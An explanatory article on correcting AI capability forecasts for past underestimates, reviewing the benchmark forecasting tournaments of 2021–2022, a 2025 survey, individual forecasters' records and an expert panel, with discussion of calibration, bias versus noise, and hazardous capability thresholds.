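# Correcting AI capability forecasts for past underestimates of progress

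## What it means to correct a forecast for past bias

AI capability forecasting means predicting how well AI systems will perform a defined task by a given date, or when they will first perform it to a given standard. Forecasters do this in tournaments, on public prediction platforms, in expert surveys and inside AI companies. Officials use the forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for a new danger, and developers use them to get safeguards in place before a model requires them.

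Correcting a forecast for past bias means measuring how far earlier forecasts fell short of actual progress, on average, and adjusting new ones to match. In tournaments that began in 2021 and 2022, forecasters mostly expected lower test scores than AI systems went on to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among its core findings that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated.

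### What forecasters predict, and who they are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Two benchmarks come up often in the forecasting record. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems for which the system must produce its own answer, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The state-of-the-art score on a benchmark is the highest score any system has credibly reached by a given date. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a series of forecasts of these scores, which Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began commissioning in 2021.

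The size of a forecast's past error, and so of any correction based on it, depends on which result counts as the outcome. For the MATH question that closed on June 30, 2023, the official outcome was 69.6%. The paper behind that score also described a technique that added about 10 points, but its developers had trained it on data that the question's rules excluded. Within weeks of the closing date, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3%. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether such a score could ever count, since the question's designers had assumed no calculator. A forecast of 65% was therefore too low by about 5, 15 or 19 points, depending on which result is used.

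*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer tells systems apart. It also lists a lack of resolved forecasts, those whose outcomes are known, among the field's weaknesses. By the time a decent number of forecast errors has accumulated on one benchmark, forecasters have usually moved on to another, so anyone who uses the old errors has to assume that they apply to the new one.

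Most of the forecasts discussed in this literature come from superforecasters and domain experts. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, who may know little about AI. A domain expert specializes in the subject of the question, such as an AI researcher forecasting a benchmark score or a virologist forecasting a pandemic. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from both groups and asked them to try to change each other's minds. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that the two groups had nearly identical accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved.

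The same participants who underestimated AI were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Their errors therefore depended on the subject rather than on a general tendency to underestimate technology, and a correction based on one kind of question may not apply to another.

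### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads 100% of her probability over the possible outcomes rather than giving a single number, and she puts more of it on the outcomes she thinks are more likely. This is called a probability distribution. Its median is the point with half of the probability on each side, and people who quote "the forecast" as one figure usually mean the median.

The outcome percentile is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay at or below the true result. In July 2022 Steinhardt published distributions for the MATH and MMLU scores of June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile. He had given 59% probability to a higher score, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The MMLU result, which Steinhardt records as 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile, a mild underestimate.

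Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster should see about half of the outcomes land above her 50th percentile and about one in ten above her 90th. If outcomes keep landing above her 90th percentile, she is underestimating progress. If too many outcomes fall at both extremes, her distributions are too narrow, which requires a different correction.

Two forecasts can miss by about the same amount even when the outcome falls at different percentiles of each. In 2022, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the persuasion tournament both forecast the MATH score for 2024. Their medians were 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A true score of 96% would have been about 15 points above both medians, but below his 95th percentile and above theirs. Raising the experts' median would reduce that miss but would not fix a range that was too narrow.

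When a forecast of a date underestimates progress, the true date falls at a low percentile of the forecast, rather than the high percentile seen with scores. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, so the true date fell at roughly the 2nd percentile of their distribution.

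### Error, bias and noise

Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define forecast error as the observation minus the forecast. If the median forecast for a benchmark score is 60% and the actual score is 72%, the error is +12 points, and the positive error means that the forecaster underestimated progress. The textbook chapter *Error measures* defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and a reader who mixes up the two conventions will correct in the wrong direction. For dates, it is convenient to subtract the outcome from the forecast, so that a positive error still means progress was underestimated. An event forecast for 2030 that happens in 2025 then has an error of +5 years.

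Bias is the average forecast error over many questions, and noise is the scatter of the individual errors around that average. Five benchmark forecasts from a hypothetical forecaster illustrate the difference.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Error minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52% | +12 | +2 |
| B | 55% | 58% | +3 | −7 |
| C | 62% | 78% | +16 | +6 |
| D | 30% | 34% | +4 | −6 |
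| E | 70% | 85% | +15 | +5 |

The five errors add up to 50, so the bias is +10 points. The last column is the noise, which always sums to zero. If this forecaster had raised every forecast by 10 points, her typical miss would have dropped from 10 points to 5.2, but her forecasts on B and D would have been worse. On B, she would have gone from 3 points too low to 7 points too high.

A second forecaster has errors of +14, −11, +9, −16 and +4. Her typical miss is 10.8 points, slightly larger than the first forecaster's, but her errors average zero, so she has no bias to remove. Her record gives no reason to push the next forecast up rather than down.

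The 10-point correction in the first example is calculated from the same five outcomes used to show that it improves the forecasts. It needs to improve the sixth forecast, but five errors are a poor guide to whether it will. With errors as scattered as those in the table, the standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying bias runs from about 2 points to about 18.

Even that interval is too narrow for AI, because it treats the five errors as independent. The two June 2023 results that Steinhardt forecast both came from GPT-4. The model set the MMLU record directly, and researchers set the MATH record by training it further on mathematics. One unexpectedly strong model can raise a dozen scores at once, so a dozen forecast errors may amount to only one independent observation.

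### Hazardous capability thresholds

Correction matters most for forecasts about hazardous capability thresholds, and much less for forecasts of exam scores. A hazardous capability threshold is a defined level of ability, for example in biology or cyberattacks, at which an AI developer or a government treats a model as more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, sets one threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and to use them with potentially catastrophic results. For models at that level, Anthropic plans protections that include automatic filters against dangerous uses, rewards for outsiders who find ways around those filters, and tighter security.

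That definition does not specify a score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The wording of thresholds can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic revised a related threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, to fit the threat better. Anyone forecasting when a model will pass a threshold is therefore predicting the company's judgment as well as the model's ability, and there is no obvious way to convert a past error of 10 points on MATH into a number of months.

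Forecasts can decide whether a company treats a threshold as met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and its policy allows it to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based that determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. If a developer's internal forecasts underestimate progress, it will make this kind of determination late and apply the attached safeguards late.

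### Should the next forecast go up?

Suppose that past forecasts were too low by a known amount. Should a forecaster raise new ones by that amount?

Adding a forecaster's past error to a new forecast makes sense only if the error is likely to persist. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light today will probably read two kilos light tomorrow, so adding two kilos corrects it. Forecasters, however, can read about their mistakes and adjust. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited the early results of Steinhardt's series and took them as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". If that participant then raised the forecast, adding the old error would correct for the same mistake twice.

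No single correction fits the later results either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Adding 20 points to both forecasts would have corrected the one for Cybench but made the one for FrontierMath about 19 points too high.

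There are three ways to respond to a record of underestimates. A forecaster can subtract the bias by raising each new forecast by the average past error, without changing the reasoning behind it. She can also repair the causes of the error, as Steinhardt began to do when he reviewed his reasoning and noticed he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Or the people who need the forecast can get it from other forecasters, human or AI, with a better record. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the top AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

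## The underestimates in the tournaments begun in 2021 and 2022

The case for raising AI forecasts rests largely on two tournaments. Steinhardt commissioned the first in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays its members for accurate forecasts. The second was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The two tournaments produced fewer independent misses than a quick count suggests, and the size of the most famous miss depends on the day a single result came out.

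### The first Hypermind round

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking foundation, provided the funding. Its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) records a $147,180 contract with Hypermind for forecasts on AI development.

In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters predicted the state-of-the-art scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognize what is happening in a video. The fourth, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measures how accurately an image classifier labels pictures altered slightly to fool it. Forecasters also answered two questions about computing power.

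Between 60 and 70 people entered probability distributions in August and September 2021, and Hypermind combined these into a crowd forecast. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years, with the smallest share going to the first. The results for June 2022 are below.

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
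| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (images) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, the range it gave a nine in ten chance of containing the result. A well-calibrated crowd would miss this way on about one question in ten, but this crowd missed on two out of four. The other two results were somewhat surprising but fell inside the interval.

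The misses look worse when measured as gains from the starting scores. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, so the crowd was expecting a gain of 5.8 points by the following June. The actual gain was 43.4 points, more than seven times as much. On MMLU, where the best score was 49.8%, the crowd expected a gain of 7.3 points and the actual gain was 17.7.

Steinhardt thought the forecasters he had hired were bold. They predicted that accuracy on MATH would rise to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and in 2021 he found the last figure hard to believe. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. When Steinhardt's group first released the MATH problems, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. By the end of 2022, Steinhardt was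 describing progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted" in a talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022).

Forecasts had not usually underestimated AI progress before then. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, had if anything expected slightly more AI progress than occurred, although the evidence for that was weak.

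### The day the MATH result appeared

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google released the result on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt was told this was a coincidence.

If Google had released Minerva a day later, on July 1, the official result would have been about 7%. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would then have been nearly 6 points too high, and Steinhardt would have reported that forecasters slightly overestimated progress in mathematics. With everything else unchanged, the average forecast error across the four benchmarks would have been +0.8 points instead of +11.6, which is close to no bias.

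The forecasters would have been no better at predicting progress in that case. Minerva would have counted toward the 2023 question instead, for which the same crowd had forecast 21%, and the miss would have shown up a year later. But the coincidence makes the average error unreliable. Benchmark records can jump by 40 points overnight, so an average of errors at one fixed date depends heavily on whether a jump falls before or after it. Anyone who had computed a correction from the first round alone would have got either 12 points or 1 point, depending on when Google published Minerva.

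The same forecasting error is much steadier when measured in time. The crowd expected MATH scores to pass 50% shortly before June 2025, but they did so in June 2022, about three years early, and publishing the result a day later would have changed that gap by only a day.

### The later rounds

Forecasters could revise their predictions before each new round. For June 2023, the Hypermind crowd's forecast range for MATH included the actual result of 69.6%. On MMLU, the crowd's median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, but the result was 86.4%, again far outside their distribution.

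The second MMLU miss is harder to excuse than the first. Steinhardt recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that he said publicly in July 2022 that 72.5% looked too low, because just combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would give about 74.2%. The Hypermind question stayed open until August 14, so its forecasters had four weeks to read this and react. Steinhardt's own forecasts, already registered by then, allowed comfortably for both results, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. The information needed for a reasonable forecast was therefore available in the summer of 2022, at least to people following the field.

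No evaluation of the 2024 and 2025 rounds appears to have been published, but for MATH, other results put limits on how far off the original forecasts were. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, was about the best score before January 1, 2025, and resolved at 94.8%. Because a record score can't fall, the record must have been between 69.6% and 94.8% in June 2024 and at least 94.8% in June 2025, assuming the same kinds of results count for both questions.

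| Date | MATH forecast made in 2021 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 69.6% to 94.8% | +39 to +64 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% or more | +43 to +48 |

The four large underestimates in the table reflect a single bad judgment, made in 2021, about how hard competition mathematics would be for language models. The same people made all four forecasts in the same few weeks. Once Minerva had scored 50.3%, the forecasts of 21% and 31% were already certain to be too low.

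Official resolutions are also slow. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) covered several dates and closed to new forecasts in June 2025. It was still unresolved in October 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second tournament was far more elaborate than the first, and AI benchmarks were a small part of it. Its organizers mainly wanted to know how likely people thought it was that AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases or something else would kill a large share of humanity by 2100. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and one of the organizers, says the team spent about six months on definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event. The organizers included short-term questions partly to find out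 whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the distant future.

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a forum post about the findings, reverses these numbers. The experts came from several fields, including about ten who specialized in nuclear risk, so only some of the 80 specialized in AI. Over four months, participants worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not change their forecasts after October 31, 2022.

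By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned how well AI performed on a test: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
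|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

### What the probabilities refer to

For the three benchmarks, participants gave distributions over possible scores, and the organizers later looked up where the actual result fell. The 9.3% for MATH must be the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached, because any forecaster would give a tiny probability to one exact score. The MATH result fell at roughly the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th. The olympiad figures refer to a date instead of a score.

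Read this way, a figure of 50% would mean the result fell exactly at the group's median. All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, though the experts came close on QuALITY.

The figures also cannot be converted into errors in percentage points without the scores behind them. Steinhardt's account gives the AI experts' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 as 95%. If the tournament had counted the 94.8% that settled Barnett's question, the experts would have given that outcome a probability of about 5%, but the Institute reports 21.4%. The tournament question may have closed earlier in 2024, when the record was lower, or its rules may have excluded some results. The Institute may also have combined the individual forecasts differently, since averaging everyone's probability of a high score usually gives a larger number than taking the median forecaster's.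 Whatever the reason, pairing the 21.4% with a score from another source will give the wrong correction.

To measure how strong this evidence of bias is, suppose a group of forecasters is perfectly calibrated and the four questions are independent. Each of the group's four probabilities is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that they add up to *s* or less, for any *s* up to 1, is *s*⁴/24. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.389, and the chance of a total that low is about 1 in 1,000. The experts' add up to 0.985, for a chance of about 1 in 25.

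However, the questions were related, since three of the four were tests of language models. In the extreme case where one burst of progress drove all four outcomes, the chances become about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. The true chances are somewhere between the extremes, so the evidence that the superforecasters were biased is fairly convincing. The experts' results fit a group that was somewhat too cautious, but a well-calibrated group would also produce them now and then.

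Together, the two tournaments provide less evidence than two independent tournaments would. Both included questions on MATH and MMLU, so many of the same models determined their outcomes, and at least one person took part in both. Some participants in the 2022 tournament had also read about the first Hypermind round before making their final forecasts.

The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% also leave out the resolved questions about indicators of AI progress other than these four. They show only how well the two groups forecast test results, which is narrower than forecasting AI progress as a whole.

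### Climate technology went the other way

The same tournament produced large errors in the opposite direction. Both groups were even further off on direct air capture, the use of machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, than on the cost of renewable hydrogen. These machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the median domain expert had expected 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

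The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all four AI questions and both climate questions. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may have done better on AI because of what they knew about it, or because specialists are generally optimistic about their own field and that optimism happened to be right for AI but not for climate. Two climate questions are too few to tell, and the AI and climate experts were presumably different people.

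The superforecasters' carbon capture forecast was 32 times too high. If they had concluded from 2022 that technology moves faster than they think, and had raised that forecast accordingly, it would have been even less accurate.

### Narrow interfaces, low effort and stale forecasts

A bias is only worth correcting for if it comes from the forecasters themselves. If it came from the way the tournaments collected forecasts, it should disappear when that method improves. There are three possible causes, and the evidence bears differently on each.

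The first is Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. The limits varied from question to question, and Lifland complained about them in 2021, before any results were in. After the first round, he thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been free to widen it. On MATH, he had not used all the width the software allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

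That seems about right for the crowd too. A cap on width can leave a result outside the interval, which may well account for part of the first MMLU miss, but it cannot explain why the middle of the MATH forecast was at 12.7%. A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 post who had entered both tournaments suggested another flaw that could have lowered the middle as well. Hypermind displayed the current score next to the question, and he guessed that this pulled uninformed forecasters down toward it. No one seems to have tested the idea.

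Low effort is the second possible explanation, since the prizes were small. Steinhardt put the average payout at about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. The first round paid even less, because only $3,000 of the $30,000 total was for 2022. Split evenly over six questions and 65 people, that is about $8 per person for each question, such as predicting performance on MATH ten months ahead.

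Steinhardt had also bought a forecast that avoided both problems. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used a different tool, which accepted distributions of any shape. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the score AI reached in 2022. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%.

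Samotsvety's forecast is the best single piece of evidence that the MATH miss was a real error of judgment. The group had skill, money, interest and a free choice of distribution, and still expected far too little progress. But this is one forecast on one benchmark, the one everyone else got most wrong, so it is weak evidence about whether more effort would have helped on MMLU.

Effort clearly mattered in the persuasion tournament. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only about 5 points above what Minerva had already scored. They had not taken Minerva into account, possibly because they ran out of time. By the final stage they had raised their forecasts considerably. The 9.3% probability that the Institute reports must come from these revised forecasts, since the early ones gave less than a 5% chance to any score above 55%. The superforecasters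 therefore still underestimated progress after they had caught up on recent results.

The last candidate explanation is stale forecasts. Some members of a forecasting platform enter a prediction and never update it, and their old numbers pull down the crowd's forecast as the record score rises. A reader asked Steinhardt whether this explained Hypermind's poor showing in 2023, but got no answer. Staleness cannot explain the first round, where the forecasts were less than a year old and Minerva appeared only on the last day. For 2023, the MATH forecast offers a partial check. If many forecasts from 2021, which had a median of 21%, had still been in the pool, the crowd's distribution should have sat well below the actual 69.6%. But the result fell within the distribution, which was narrower than Steinhardt's own, so most forecasters must have updated on MATH. They may have done so because Minerva's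 leap had been in the news, and left their MMLU forecasts alone, so staleness could still explain the second MMLU miss.

The persuasion tournament's forecasts became final a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A test of foresight needs forecasts fixed in advance, but errors in forecasts made one length of time ahead are a poor guide to errors at another. The 2022 participants were forecasting roughly two years ahead on the benchmarks and almost three on the olympiad, whereas Hypermind's first-round forecasters were looking nine or ten months ahead.

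The reader who had entered both tournaments said he stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A few people therefore already knew the score that Hypermind's forecasters missed by so much in 2023, while the rest were trying to predict a number that someone had already measured.

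## How the errors changed once forecasters had seen them

By the end of 2024, Steinhardt had published two reviews of the forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU, the first more than two years earlier, so anyone who followed AI forecasting could have read about them. If forecasters learn from such reviews, their next forecasts should have been less biased, and a correction based on the earlier errors would already have been out of date.

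The best evidence comes from a survey about 2025, which the website AI Digest ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) set out the questions and checked the forecasts in May. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results after the year ended.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, so they already paid attention to AI. Almost three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

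The survey asked respondents to forecast the best score by December 31, 2025 on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. These were RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems), SWE-bench Verified (real software issues to fix), Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and OSWorld (everyday computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document). On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code supplied with the problem and 1 matches an expert's solution. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

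| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 76.5% |

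The average error on the four benchmarks scored in percent was +6.6 points, roughly half the +11.6 average in Hypermind's first round. This is weak evidence that the bias shrank, because if Google had published Minerva a day later, Hypermind's average would have been +0.8 and the bias would seem to have grown eightfold.

The gains that forecasters expected are more informative. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected scores to rise by 5.8 points on MATH and 7.3 on MMLU in about ten months. The survey's respondents expected scores on the four benchmarks to rise by 27 to 38 points in a year, and the scores actually rose by 26 to 48.

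Some of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The OSWorld result was originally 66.3%, and its revision to 72.6% doubled the forecast error. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents had predicted scores on a somewhat different test.

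Pooled over the five benchmarks, about 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected. In the 2022 tournament, the MATH and MMLU results were both above the superforecasters' 90th percentile, so a central 80% interval would have missed them. However, the 81% rests on only five outcomes, because all the intervals for a benchmark were compared with the same result, such as the 82% score on Cybench. Intervals were also optional, and fewer than four in ten of those who answered a question gave a usable one for it. Those who did may be more careful than the rest. On AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the intervals contained the result, and the median forecast was about half the true figure.

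### FrontierMath before and after o3

The median FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a point, but few forecasters deserve credit for its accuracy. On December 20, 2024, during the survey, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved about a quarter of the benchmark's problems, up from a previous record of 2%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

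Epoch AI puts the median of the earlier forecasts "around 30%" below the final result and the median of the later ones around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3 had beaten the early median before the end of 2024. The two medians were therefore about 11% and 51%. Pooling the two groups gave 40%, a figure that depended on the mix of early and late respondents. If AI Digest had closed the survey a week before Christmas, its FrontierMath error would have been about +30 points, nearly as large as the 2022 error on MATH, whereas opening the survey in January would have made it about −10.

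After one announcement, the median forecast shifted by about 40 points, when a shift of 30 would have been right. Different people answered before and after, but that alone seems very unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Epoch AI's reviewer went further than the median respondent, expecting in May 2025 a score clearly above 50% and considering 75% a reasonable forecast. The reviewer later blamed the mistake partly on reading too much into o3.

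Two facts about the test make the overshoot weaker evidence that forecasters had come to overestimate AI. The 24% that later respondents started from came from OpenAI's own evaluation, whereas Epoch AI's highest measurement for o3 was 18.7%. Also, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A correct answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong, so the 40.7% may understate what AI systems could do at the end of 2025. The official error still stands, because forecasters had to predict the score on the test as it was.

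Misleading starting scores also affected two other benchmarks. For Cybench, the survey gave the record as 35%, because its organizers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points. Starting from 45%, the same rise would have put their forecast at 72% and halved their error. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but that was the best of five attempts, and the survey counted only single attempts. The best valid score in December was 62%.

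In all three cases, the error was in the direction the wrong starting score would have pushed the forecast. One of Steinhardt's readers had suspected that Hypermind's display of the current score lowered forecasts in the same way. If the starting scores did influence the forecasts, part of each error came from what respondents were told about the present, and it would be a mistake to add that part to their next forecast as a correction for pessimism about the future.

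Starting scores do not fully explain the errors. Of the few dozen people who gave reasons for their Cybench forecasts, many expected AI companies to withhold high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard but did not extrapolate the trend in scores.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Respondents change from one survey to the next, so it helps to follow one person. Ajeya Cotra, who has researched AI forecasting for years, registered her answers to the AI Digest survey on December 13, 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and finished third. In January 2026, she found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. This surprised her a little because the conventional wisdom was that people underestimate benchmark progress, and she felt she had done so herself in earlier years.

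Cotra then published forecasts for the end of 2026, including one for time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organization that tests AI systems on long tasks, had measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate on software work. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up.

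Her forecast held up for about six weeks. In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which amounted to more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. The estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the model. By early March, she recalls in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast seemed clearly too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could still be measured.

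If she had corrected her January forecasts for her past errors, she would have lowered those forecasts, because her 2025 errors on benchmarks were mostly negative. Her forecast for software would then have been even further off.

Cotra's forecast for a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, held up better. The index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. When she made her forecast, the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted it would reach 169. By mid-September GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. That is 80% of the rise she expected in about 70% of the time, so her forecast looks only slightly cautious.

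She had also named ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI could do each one by the end of 2026, giving five of them about 80% and the other five about 20%. In August she scored the tasks with the help of two AI models.

| Area | Task at about 80% | August 13 | Task at about 20% | August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
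| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

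Cotra had the impression that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the August scores were roughly on track to match her probabilities, which implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December 31. However, ten tasks are too few to show much bias either way.

In January she had also given probabilities for more extreme milestones, including a 10% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In August she wrote that she did not necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" these probabilities because the easier milestones had come early. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI, so fast progress on them may be weak evidence of fast progress elsewhere.

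### A panel that still expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now collects monthly forecasts from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming contests. The Forecasting Research Institute had released its findings on the tournament's misses, summarized in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only that September. The median expert still expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 forecast will be at least 19 points too low. The Institute's *What Experts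 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The 19-point difference comes from a set of only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the Institute's post pointed out. The four best models had each solved one of them when the panel was asked. A score of 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With five solved out of 15, a standard 95% interval for a model's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. A record is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to include some luck. The same reader noted that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

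The direction of the error is harder to dismiss, because the panel came close to underestimating progress again within months. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, it forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the rise the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

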